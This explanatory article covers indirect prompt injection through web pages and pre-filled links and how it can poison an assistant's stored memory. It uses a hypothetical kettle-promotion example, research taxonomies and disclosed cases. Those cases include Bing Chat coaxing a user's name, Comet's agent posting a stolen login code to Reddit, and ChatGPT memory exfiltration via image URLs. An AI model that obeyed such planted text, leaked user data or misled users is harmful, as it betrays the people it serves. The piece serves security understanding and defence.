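# Prompt injection through web pages and pre-filled prompts, and its relation to memory poisoning

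## What a web-reading assistant takes in, and what prompt injection is

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, and an application that passes it messages and carries out some of the commands it writes. Many assistants now read web pages for their users, and some keep notes from one conversation to the next. Prompt injection occurs when a language model treats text from someone other than the user or the developer as an instruction and follows it. Memory poisoning puts false information or unwanted instructions into an assistant's stored notes, so that they affect later conversations. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) classes prompt injection as social engineering, like phishing, except that the scam targets the software reading for a person instead of the person.

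### How the context comes together

A language model keeps nothing between replies and cannot open a web page by itself. For each reply, the application gives the model one long text, called the context, which has to contain whatever the model needs to know about the user, the task or the page. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens the model is given when it generates text.

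Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a page that compares three kettles. By the time the answer appears, the context contains something like this:

- The developer's instructions: what the assistant is for, how it should answer, which tools it has. Users mostly never see these.
- The user's message, with the page's address, and any earlier turns of the conversation.
- The text of the page.
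- Memories, if the product has them: stored notes from earlier conversations.

The page reaches the model through a loop that OpenAI (2025) describes in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The model writes a message addressed to a browsing tool. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model marks a message as the end of its turn. The application, not the model, sets each message's role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The application then converts the whole list of messages into a single sequence of tokens. The roles typically remain as markers, but the kettle page and the user's request are now in the same sequence.

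That stream has a maximum length. When a conversation exceeds it, ChatGPT cuts parts of the conversation and tends to keep the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not notice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. A session is one conversation or one task. When it ends, the application discards the context, and only what it has stored as memory can return in a later session.

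### A line in the page

Suppose someone has added a line at the bottom of the kettle page, in white letters on a white background, asking AI systems to describe one of the three (call it the Alder) as the best on the market. The user doesn't see the line, but the assistant receives the page as text, with the line included. If the summary praises the Alder because of that line, the prompt injection has worked. The line is the payload, the planted text meant to change what the assistant does.

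In OpenAI's Model Spec, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, while tool results and quoted text have no authority by default. The model should therefore treat an instruction inside a fetched page as information about the page. In one of OpenAI's examples, which closely resembles the kettle case, a website contains a line asking language models to put a certain link in their answer, and the correct response leaves the link out. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, in August 2026, but the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

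The model only learns this ranking in training, and no part of the software enforces it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) attributes prompt injection and several other safety failures to the same root cause, which is that the model receives instructions from several sources and may follow the wrong one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to how applications are built, because they put developer instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context with no reliable mechanism to keep them separate.

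A rule to ignore every instruction in fetched text would not work either, because users often want the assistant to follow some of them. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to respect the project's README file. Someone who sends it to the company wiki to apply a new procedure has asked it to do what the page says. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for the assistant to use judgment, following instructions in tool text that are clearly intended and low in risk, ignoring those that are clearly unrelated, and asking when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage.

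The kettle line is slightly awkward for that kind of judgment because it doesn't contradict anything the user typed. A single paragraph can satisfy both "Summarise this page" and "call the Alder the best", so a model that looks only for open conflict between a higher and a lower instruction would find none. To reject the line, the model has to assume that the user wanted a summary nobody had slanted for their own benefit.

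### Where the names come from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he told GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation and output a mocking phrase, which GPT-3 did. It did so again when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and proposed calling it prompt injection, after SQL injection.

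SQL injection is an old weakness of database software. A developer writes a query as a fixed string and inserts text from a visitor, such as a username. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the username early and add a command, such as one that deletes a table. The remedy is to send the query and the username to the database separately, so the database never reads the username as a command. Willison hoped language models could likewise take instructions in one slot and data in another. But one OpenAI model already had two such slots, and text in the data slot could still override the instructions. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of language models at the time.

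In Goodside's examples, the person typing is the attacker and the target is the developer's instructions, which makes them direct prompt injection. Within days, the same thing happened to a recruitment startup when it released a Twitter bot that answered every mention of remote work, and strangers soon got the bot to post threats. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to do something its maker has forbidden, such as give a recipe for a weapon. Willison distinguishes the two because developers who treat prompt injection as jailbreaking will tend to see it as an embarrassment for the model vendor rather than a vulnerability in their own product.

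Indirect prompt injection is prompt injection that arrives in material the assistant reads for its user, such as a web page, an email or a file. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an attacker no longer needs access to the assistant and can simply write something it is likely to fetch. They tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, through a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read whatever page the user had open. The assistant followed instructions they had put in HTML comments, which are parts of a page's code that browsers don't display. At that time, Bing Chat would end the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page.

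These demonstrations gave example outputs but no success rates, and the models they used are now more than three years old. They don't show how often a 2026 assistant would follow the kettle line. The structural claim that retrieval blurs the distinction between data and instructions has held up better, and Khodayari and colleagues describe the same weakness in similar terms.

### The same line by link and from memory

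The Alder's promoter can also put instructions in a link instead of on the page. The link's address can carry a message, called a pre-filled prompt, that appears in the assistant's input box when the user opens the link. Some assistants send the message at once. Suppose the kettle site has a button that offers an AI summary. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a request already written to summarise the page and describe the Alder as the best on the market.

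That message has the user role. The Model Spec treats unquoted text in a user message as an instruction with the user's authority, so a model that followed the ranking perfectly would praise the kettle. The usual terms don't quite fit this case, because the text is in the user's message, as in a direct injection, but a stranger wrote it, as in an indirect one. Greshake and colleagues describe a similar category, user-driven injection, in which an attacker tricks people into entering the malicious text themselves, for example by slipping an extra instruction into a snippet they copy from a website.

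OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to watch for instructions in pasted text that the user may not have intended. In one example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to the team. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. The assistant should write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. To do this, the assistant has to tell the user's words from a stranger's, which may not be possible with a pre-filled prompt because the stranger wrote the whole message. The only remaining safeguard is that the user may read the prompt before sending it, if the product waits for them to press enter.

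Once the line is stored in memory, it can take effect later without the page or link. For example, an assistant might read the kettle page in March and store a note that the Alder is the best kettle. In April, when the user has probably forgotten the page, they ask for wedding-present ideas. The application adds the note to the context alongside true notes about the user's budget and taste, and the assistant includes the Alder in its answer.

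Greshake and colleagues built a simple version of this in 2023. They gave a chat application based on GPT-4 a small memory it could read and write. During one session, an injected prompt made the model save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then resumed following the injected instruction, a harmless one to talk like a pirate. The demonstration is weaker than the kettle story because the user had to ask for the memory. Some current products load saved notes without such a request, such as Claude Code, which puts a file of standing notes into the context at the start of a session.

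*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by how long they take to show: within one call to the model, within one session, or across sessions. A further class covers attacks that sit in the model's training or have no single payload. The kettle line in the page or the link is at the short end of that scale. The note from March is a cross-session attack, and Chu points out that in such attacks neither the planting nor the use has to look unusual.

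### What turns an odd answer into harm

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the assistant can access and do. If an assistant overpraises a kettle, the bad advice does little harm if the user compares prices and reviews anyway. OpenAI contrasts two cases. In one, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and an instruction planted in a listing gets the assistant to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria. In the other, a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and an instruction planted in one of them gets the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

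Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that attackers can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. The page, the link and the memory each supply the untrusted content. The assistant's ability to communicate with the outside is easy to underestimate. Even an assistant that cannot send email can leak data by opening a web address, because the server receives the address and any data in it. In an example from the Model Spec, a user mentions a social security number while asking about a tax credit, and a page found in the search recommends an instant check at an address with the number and the user's income filled in. Opening that address would send both to the server. Willison adds that data can also leak when the assistant loads an image or the user clicks a link.

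An assistant that can take actions can also do damage without leaking any data. OpenAI lists spending money, deleting files, changing documents and widening permissions among the side effects its models should minimize. Products are gaining such abilities. OpenAI's release notes page, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), introduces ChatGPT Wallet, which lets the assistant pay for purchases on the user's behalf. The user reviews the merchant, items and total before approving the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. This gives the user a chance to catch a purchase prompted by a planted instruction, but the instruction could still influence which products the assistant puts in the basket.

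A distorted answer can still do harm, even if the assistant has no access to private data and no tool beyond reading. Greshake and colleagues count false summaries and hidden sources among the harms, and they worry about people who rely on an assistant for medical, financial or legal documents and can't easily check its answers.

### Search chatbots, browser agents and assistants with memory

Khodayari and colleagues use "web agent" for anything from a chatbot with a search function to software that navigates pages on its own, and also for custom tools that do one narrow job, such as watching a page for price changes. It matters a good deal which of these reads the kettle line.

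A chatbot with web search fetches pages and writes an answer. It can do harm through the answer, the links in that answer, and the addresses it requests. It can leak only what is in its context, but this includes whatever the user has told it and any memories the application has loaded.

A browser agent clicks, fills in forms and downloads files, often in accounts where the user is logged in. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said this creates greater risk because attackers have far more places to hide an instruction, including advertisements and embedded documents, and far more actions to exploit. Its example is an email that looks like a vendor's inquiry but contains white text telling the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies the user asked for. On its help page for Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, Anthropic calls prompt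 injection the biggest risk for such tools. Access to logged-in accounts matters as much as the ability to act, because an attacker can steal much more through an agent researching holidays when the user's mailbox is open than when no accounts are.

Memory can be added to either. It gives the assistant no new actions, but it can carry an injected line into later sessions. Without it, the line has no further effect once the session ends and the application discards the context. A search chatbot may pick up a line in a session where the worst it can do is praise a product, and that line may come back in a later session, perhaps after the user has connected a mailbox or a payment card.

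## How injection and memory poisoning differ and overlap

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

At each step, a language model uses all the tokens in its context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The kettle page has to affect those probabilities for the model to summarize it. The planted line affects them in the same way as the sentences about capacity and price do, because the calculation has no separate step for executing instructions.

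In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. David C had noticed that security professionals who know web applications tend to assume the two attacks are alike. Both do start the same way, with a developer who joins trusted instructions to untrusted text and then acts as if there were a boundary between them.

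The remedy for SQL injection, called a parameterised query, does not work for prompt injection. A database engine executes instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries rely on that difference and work whatever the visitor types. A language model has no such distinction between instructions and data. David C lists the usual countermeasures (detecting injections, training models to put instructions above data, and marking the data as data) and describes them all as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

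In the post, David C offers another comparison, between prompt injection and the confused deputy, an old term for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and damage of injection, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

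This argument rests on how the models work, not on measurements, and David C hedges it, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Training could still make successful attacks rare, but there seems to be no way to guarantee, as a parameterised query does, that a whole type of attack fails regardless of the wording. OpenAI, which sells a browser agent and would presumably like to promise more, took a similar view that month, writing that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

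Nobody has invented a model with a true data slot, whose contents it could never obey. Such a slot would stop the white line at the bottom of the kettle page from working. It would not stop the link, because the product puts the link's text in the user's message, on the instruction side. Nor would it stop a false claim that the assistant saves as a fact. Similarly, a parameterised query stops a visitor from running a command, but the database will still store a false name that the visitor enters.

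### Written, retrieved and used

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant's memory as a store with a function that writes to it and another that retrieves from it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same parts to describe an attack that spans two sessions.

In their notation the user's input is U = (q, d), where q is what the user asks and d is the material that comes with the question, such as a web page. M is the memory at the start. The writing function W takes both and produces new notes, so that after the session the memory is

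M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later session the user supplies a new input, U′. The retrieval function R selects notes from the memory, and the model G generates the reply y from the new input and the selected notes:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The attacker adds planted text to d, which turns it into d_adv, in order to get a chosen note m into the memory. A lasting attack then has to meet three conditions:

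- Written: m ∈ W(q, d_adv, M). The assistant reads the kettle page in March and saves a note that the user prefers the Alder.
- Retrieved: m ∈ R(U′, M′). In April the user asks for wedding-present ideas, and the application brings the note into the context.
- Used: y serves the attacker's aim and not the user's. The assistant recommends the Alder because of the note.

Each condition can fail separately. The assistant may save nothing from the page, save the note but never retrieve it because the user only asks about tax, or retrieve the note but leave it out of the answer. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore the chance of a write, times the chance of retrieval given a write, times the chance of use given retrieval. If each were 80%, about half of all attempts would succeed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

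The product describes only one later session. A stored note gets another chance in every session until someone removes or overwrites it, and the attacker doesn't need to be there for any of them. Pulipaka and colleagues call this a one-to-many effect. The attack therefore may not be as hard as the product suggests when compared with an ordinary injection, which only has to work once, in the session where the assistant reads the page.

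Products fill in W and R differently. In some, the model that talks to the user also calls a memory tool to write the notes; Pulipaka and colleagues put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in this group. In others, a separate program, such as the memory manager Mem0, reads the conversation and selects what to keep. The manager may run after the reply has gone out, so a check made during the conversation would not stop it from saving a note. In principle, the assistant could ignore the kettle line while the manager, working from the same transcript, saved it.

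Retrieval varies just as much. Of the two open-source agents Dash and colleagues studied, OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes, developed by Nous Research, copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a planted note is retrieved automatically. The note also gains authority when it moves from fetched text to the system prompt, because OpenAI's Model Spec ranks fetched text lowest and the system prompt above the user.

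Some papers use "memory" for the context itself, which makes their results easy to misread. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction an agent picks up early in a task stays in the context, so the model reads it again before every later step. In its test on tasks with four tool calls, planted text succeeded 60.5% of the time when the agent met it in the first call, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. The tasks in those groups probably differed in other ways too, so repeated reading may not explain the whole gap. This persistence ends when the application discards the context, so it is not memory poisoning, which requires a write to stored memory.

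### Four channels into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which text reaches long-term memory. They distinguish these channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

In an **explicit instruction** attack, the page contains a command to save something, and the assistant carries it out. The planted text triggers the write and supplies the content. In one variant, the planted text instructs the assistant to save a note if the user answers yes. The assistant ends its summary with a question, the user says yes to that question, and the assistant saves a note the user knows nothing about.

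Under a **standing policy**, the system prompt instructs the model to save relevant or important information, as OpenClaw's did in the version the researchers examined. The model then selects what to save from every page the assistant reads. An attacker can therefore plant a memory by writing a statement that looks worth remembering, without including a command to save it.

In compaction, the application has the model condense the history when the context fills up or the session ends, then stores the result. If the summary only serves to continue the same session, nothing has reached long-term memory. The application usually doesn't instruct the model to treat the user's words differently from fetched pages. The model keeps what seems important, which tends to include claims that recur across the material. Someone who researches kettles for an hour may end up with a summary that lists "wants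 a quiet kettle" beside "the Alder is the most reliable", although the first came from the user and the second from a promoter.

Some agents, including Hermes, write up a completed task as a reusable skill. Suppose the kettle page gets the agent to check prices through a particular site. The check causes no error, so the agent saves it as part of its procedure for buying appliances. Dash and colleagues consider this the most consequential kind of memory to poison because the agent carries out a procedure, whereas a stored fact only informs its reasoning. They add that Hermes revises its skills after use and treats steps that ran without error as confirmed. They infer from this design that a bad step could become more entrenched over time, but their tests had only one follow-up session, which is too few to observe it.

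Only the explicit-instruction channel depends on the assistant obeying a stranger. In the standing-policy and compaction channels, the assistant can store a stranger's claim as though it were established, without following any planted instruction. Dash and colleagues trace this to a separate weakness, the model's failure to track where a statement came from. This weakness is related to the missing boundary between instructions and data, but a model could in theory be good at refusing commands in web pages and still be poor at remembering the source of each statement.

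The procedure channel can involve both. An injected command may get the agent to take the extra step, which the agent then saves because it routinely writes up successful tasks. An external memory manager such as Mem0 fits the scheme less neatly. It is most like a standing policy, but one applied by a program other than the agent.

Dash and colleagues also found that agents typically have no check between deciding to save something and saving it, so the text produced by the model or the summarization step goes straight into the memory store.

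### Commands and ordinary-looking claims

A detector that scans web pages for suspicious text would catch only some of these attacks. Dash and colleagues call a payload strong-signal if its raw text contains a recognisable pattern, such as an instruction to remember something, a phrase like "from now on", or a statement of the user's preferences. In one of their examples, a web page contains an instruction for the assistant to remember that the user likes to skip two-factor authentication, the second check at login.

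A weak-signal payload has no such pattern. Their example is a document for network administrators that describes re-entering a password at an outside address as standard procedure. The agent saves this as company policy. The wording doesn't reveal the attack, because whether it is one depends on who owns the address. In the kettle case, a page might falsely state that both of the Alder's rivals had been recalled for faulty lids, in the same words a true report would use.

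By this measure, the researchers class three of their six types of attack as strong-signal (explicit commands, conditional commands and repeated claims) and three as weak-signal (plausible false facts, invented records of past tasks and poisoned procedures). Repeated claims fit the strong-signal group poorly. The researchers' example contains no command, just several versions of the statement that returning users can skip the login check, so the repetition is its only pattern. Their instructions for generating test cases also allow weak-signal versions of this type.

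How suspicious a memory command looks also depends on where it appears. "Remember that I prefer quiet kettles" is a normal request from a user, and the memory feature exists to obey it. The same words at the bottom of a shop's web page are suspicious because a shop has no legitimate reason to give that instruction. A pre-filled prompt puts such a command in the user's message, where it looks normal again. The promotional links that Microsoft described on its security blog in February 2026 contain prompts that request a summary and then instruct the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The command is easy to spot, but nothing in the message shows that a marketing department wrote it.

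### The cases side by side

An attack involves prompt injection if a stranger's text is treated as an instruction, and memory poisoning if the effect is stored in memory. It can involve either or both, as the kettle cases show.

| Case | Kettle version | Prompt injection? | Memory poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page, effect in one session | A hidden line asks for praise of the Alder, and the summary praises it | Yes, indirect | No |
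| Page that writes to memory | A hidden line asks the assistant to remember the Alder as the user's favourite | Yes, indirect | Yes |
| Link, effect in one session | The summary button's prompt also asks for praise of the Alder | Yes, though neither "direct" nor "indirect" fits well | No |
| Link that writes to memory | The prompt also asks the assistant to remember the kettle site as a trusted source | Yes, with the same difficulty | Yes |
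| Plausible false fact, no command | The page reports an invented recall of the rival kettles, and the assistant saves it | No, because the assistant follows no instruction | Yes |
| A user's own queries | A customer of a shop's assistant, which keeps one memory for everybody, plants a record through ordinary questions | Direct, since the attacker is a user | Yes |
| Direct access to the store | Someone with access to the memory file adds a note about the Alder | No, at the time of writing | Yes |

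The attacks in the last two rows require an attacker in a different position. MINJA, a 2025 attack, works through a user's own queries. Dash and colleagues exclude memories that several users share. They also exclude attackers who can edit the memory store, because they consider such access too strong an assumption for most real deployments.

The table omits one combination, a plausible false claim that slants a single summary and does not persist after the context ends. This is ordinary misinformation, neither prompt injection nor memory poisoning.

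The "No" in the bottom row applies only to when the note is saved. If the note is "always recommend the Alder" and the model obeys it in April, the model is following a stranger's instruction, which is prompt injection through memory. A note that only describes the Alder as reliable contains no instruction. So a poisoned memory can involve an injection when the assistant saves the note, when it uses it, at both times or at neither. A defence that checks only for commands in fetched pages would cover only the injections that happen when the note is saved.

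### Whether the two are "fundamentally different"

Dash and colleagues argue that memory poisoning is "fundamentally different" from prompt injection. In their account, an injected prompt contains an explicit command that overrides the developer's instructions, and its intent is usually clear from the text. The assistant stores a poisoned memory, particularly a weak-signal one, because it looks like a legitimate fact, policy or past experience. They conclude that defenders should check what goes into memory and not rely on screening what the assistant reads.

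As evidence, the researchers ran four prompt injection defences on their memory attacks, and all four caught fewer weak-signal payloads than strong-signal ones. The best defence caught 84.4% of the strong-signal payloads but only 42.5% of the weak-signal ones. This is good evidence that ordinary-looking text gets past detectors trained to find commands. It is weaker evidence that the two attacks differ, because the researchers didn't run the same detectors on ordinary-looking payloads aimed at a single session, which might be just as hard to catch. The original kettle line is fairly close to such a payload, since it asks for praise without contradicting anything the user said.

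Their own taxonomy weakens the claim that the two attacks differ "fundamentally". Three of the six types are strong-signal, and the two that use commands exploit the same confusion of instructions and data that makes prompt injection possible. The contrast is strongest between an obvious one-session command and a subtle false memory, but those differ in both subtlety and persistence.

The stronger part of their argument is that memory poisoning lasts longer. A payload on a web page affects the assistant only while the page is in the context, so the attacker needs the assistant to read it each time. Once the payload has planted text in memory, the application itself supplies that text. By the time the text does harm, the page may be gone, the note may look like something the user said, and a scan of what the assistant is then reading will find nothing wrong.

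Microsoft defines AI memory poisoning as an outsider getting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory. It lists three routes: links with pre-filled prompts, instructions hidden in pages, emails or documents, and prompts that people are tricked into pasting. It calls the hidden instructions a form of cross-prompt injection, its name for indirect prompt injection, but later in the same post it lists memory poisoning in general as a cross-prompt injection technique. The first, narrower claim is easier to defend, because an instruction in a page that makes the assistant save something is plainly an indirect injection, whereas a link delivers its text as the user's own message. Microsoft's definition also includes false facts, which can enter memory without any injection.

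Security teams often label attacks using MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), or ATLAS. MITRE is an American non-profit that does research for the government. ATLAS has had an entry for prompt injection (AML.T0051) since October 2023 and added one for context poisoning (AML.T0080) in September 2025. It divides context poisoning into two kinds. "Memory" covers changes that carry over into future chats, and "Thread" covers instructions that stay in one conversation. A thread can last for weeks and include several people. For example, one person's message in a shared work channel can influence what an agent later does for the others. The thread is still a single context, so only the "Memory" kind involves stored notes.

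A single attack can fall under both the injection and memory entries. In MITRE's *Memory* entry, the adversary adds the notes "via Direct or Indirect Prompt Injection", so injection is the means and the lasting change is the result. Microsoft filed the promotional-link campaign under AML.T0051 for execution, the stage at which the attacker's instructions run, and under the memory part of AML.T0080 for persistence, the stage at which the attacker keeps a foothold.

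This arrangement fits the cases better than calling injection and memory poisoning "fundamentally different" or putting them in a single category, but it has gaps. MITRE defines a direct injection as one the adversary makes as a user of the model, and an indirect one as arriving through a separate data channel such as a website, so pre-filled prompts again fall between the two. Microsoft filed its links under the general entry without choosing a subtype. A false fact that an assistant saves under a standing policy is also hard to place. MITRE's "Memory" entry mentions only injection as the way in. Another entry, AML.T0099, covers false or misleading information, but it concerns data sources that an agent consults through its tools and does not mention the agent's own notes.

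### Pre-filled prompts and the attackers that researchers assume

A study of attacks has to specify a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. Dash and colleagues let the attacker plant text in web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs, but not impersonate the user or send messages through the user's channel. Pulipaka and colleagues set the same limit. In their notation, the user writes q and the attacker can alter d, the accompanying material.

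When a link carries a pre-filled prompt, a stranger writes the prompt (q) and often chooses the page to summarise (d) as well, since the prompts in Microsoft's examples usually include the page's address. Both papers' threat models therefore exclude such links, and neither paper's success rates apply to them.

Those rates could mislead in either direction. An assistant that would refuse a command found on a page might carry out the same command when it arrives as the user's message, because a memory feature exists to save what users ask it to save. But a pre-filled prompt requires the user to click, and in some products also to press enter with the whole prompt on screen. An attack through a page needs no such step once the user has asked for the page.

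## Disclosed cases of web pages that steered an assistant or wrote to its memory

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks on real products through web pages since 2023. Typically, a researcher plants instructions in a page or document, has an assistant on their own account read it, reports the result to the vendor and then publishes it. Some of these attacks affected only the session in which the assistant read the text, while others wrote to its memory.

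### Where the text hides

A browser leaves out comments in a page's code, applies colours and sizes that can make text invisible, and may keep a passage collapsed until someone clicks on it. An assistant usually receives text that a program has extracted from the page, and that program can keep the hidden words while discarding the styling that hid them. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a scenario in which the extractor does not distinguish hidden text from visible text, so the model receives both as plain prose.

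Planted text can sit in several places:

- Markup that browsers never display, such as the HTML comments Greshake and colleagues used on Bing Chat.
- Text that styling makes invisible, such as white letters on white or letters too small to notice.
- Comments and posts on other people's sites. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, point out that an attacker can post on Reddit or Facebook and so doesn't need a website.
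- Images. A model that accepts pictures can read words in them. Greshake and colleagues had some success with this in 2023 on small models, because they had no access to the version of GPT-4 that took images.

The page doesn't have to contain the whole payload. In a mock search application, Greshake and colleagues hid a short comment in a Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein. The comment made the assistant search for a keyword, and the search returned a longer set of instructions that the user never saw.

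A vendor could strip invisible text before the model reads a page. That would stop the white line on the kettle page but not a Reddit comment that any visitor can open, and it might also remove legitimate text, such as image descriptions for blind readers. Attackers may not even need to hide their instructions, because people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the page and could easily miss a visible paragraph near the end.

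### Effects within one session

In one of the Bing Chat tests, the user asked about tomorrow's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the user mentioned being a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website, with a code based on the name, and urged the user to click. Clicking would have passed the name to whoever ran the site. The planted text included the aim and an instruction to be discreet, but it did not specify a topic or a persuasion technique.

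Other planted instructions got Bing Chat to offer a fake gift card, to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and to keep *The New York Times* out of its answers. In one session it claimed the newspaper had lost its credibility and cited an irrelevant article about Twitter removing the paper's verification mark. Bing Chat could read the open page and the conversation and search the web, but it could not act in the user's accounts, so most of the harm depended on the user believing an answer or clicking a link. Greshake and colleagues used only local files to avoid exposing other people, and they reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. Their paper does not describe a fix by either company.

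Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an agent that can open pages and act in accounts where the user is logged in. In July 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own agent, found a flaw in Comet. Chaikin, an engineer at Brave, placed an instruction in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. The user opened the post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page.

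Without further action from the user, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It requested a one-time login code and read it in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It then posted the address and the code in a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read them and use them to take over the Perplexity account.

A browser's same-origin policy stops code on one site from reading another site's data. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib call such protections effectively useless here, because the agent moved between sites with the user's logins. They traced the flaw to Comet passing part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. They recommend separating the two, but say a browser should still treat the model's output as potentially unsafe once the model has read both.

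Perplexity responded quickly, but the repair took several attempts. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, Perplexity put in a first fix two days later, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, so Brave published on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. Kaul Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, writes that later disclosures showed the problem was not confined to Comet, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. (CometJacking, another attack on Comet, used a link instead of a page.)

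*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes an attack that needs no agent. The researchers used a Firefox menu command that sends the open page to ChatGPT for a summary. They added instructions to a README on the code-hosting site GitHub. ChatGPT summarised the project, then added a false notice that a new device had been connected to the user's account, with a link to an address the researchers had chosen. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page. The researchers got the same result with an ordinary web page about Kosovo, which ruled out a fault specific to GitHub.

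In another version, the answer contained a QR code that ChatGPT loaded from the researchers' storage. Scanning it moves the user to a phone, where the desktop browser's checks on suspicious links don't apply. Just displaying a remote image can also give the attacker the user's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer. The rest of the attack depends on the user trusting a warning because it appears inside ChatGPT.

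Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April, and OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce it from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. That report was first marked as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that someone had already told OpenAI about the problem. Permiso's timeline ends with publication and lists no fix.

### Effects that reached memory

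Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it in 2024. ChatGPT saves notes through an internal tool called bio. According to the security company Tenable, it does this when the user asks or when the model identifies something as important, and the application then includes the notes in every conversation. An attacker therefore mainly had to get a note saved.

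In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger tried three ways of getting outside content to write to ChatGPT's memory. When he referred to a Google document in a conversation, ChatGPT saved every bullet point in it as a memory and used the memories in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. A web page failed at first because ChatGPT fetched it but would not use the memory tool. Rehberger eventually found wordings that worked a few times, which showed him that no firm control blocked the memory tool once ChatGPT had read a web page. He guessed that OpenAI was using a second call to a language model to check for instructions. The user's main warning was a "Memory updated" message above the answer. OpenAI closed his report in May 2024 as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

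In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user had ChatGPT's Mac app look at a web page, text on the page planted a memory that instructed ChatGPT to copy everything the user typed, and every reply, to Rehberger's server. The data was sent in the address of an invisible image. Because the memory was present in every new conversation, the copying continued after the original conversation ended.

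OpenAI had begun checking image addresses in ChatGPT's web version in December 2023, but each app had to run the check itself, and the Mac app shipped without it. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, closing the channel through which data left, but Rehberger stressed that a website could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

Rehberger found that Gemini generally would not use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted material. A plain command in a document to save something would therefore probably have failed. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, describes how he got round this restriction by asking Gemini to summarise an uploaded document about Einstein.

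Planted text in a document made Gemini end its summary with an instruction to save certain personal details if the user gave one of a few common replies. Gemini then asked whether the user would like to learn more about Einstein. Rehberger typed "yes", and Gemini saved that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. When he later asked Gemini his age, it answered from the false memory.

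The attack needed that reply so that the memory write would happen in a turn where the newest message came from the user. The conditional instruction was still in the context, so Gemini treated "yes" as the user's request to save the details, although the user had only agreed to hear more about Einstein. Most people would find nothing odd in answering such a question. Dash and colleagues have since tested this pattern as a separate class of attack, which they call conditional command insertion.

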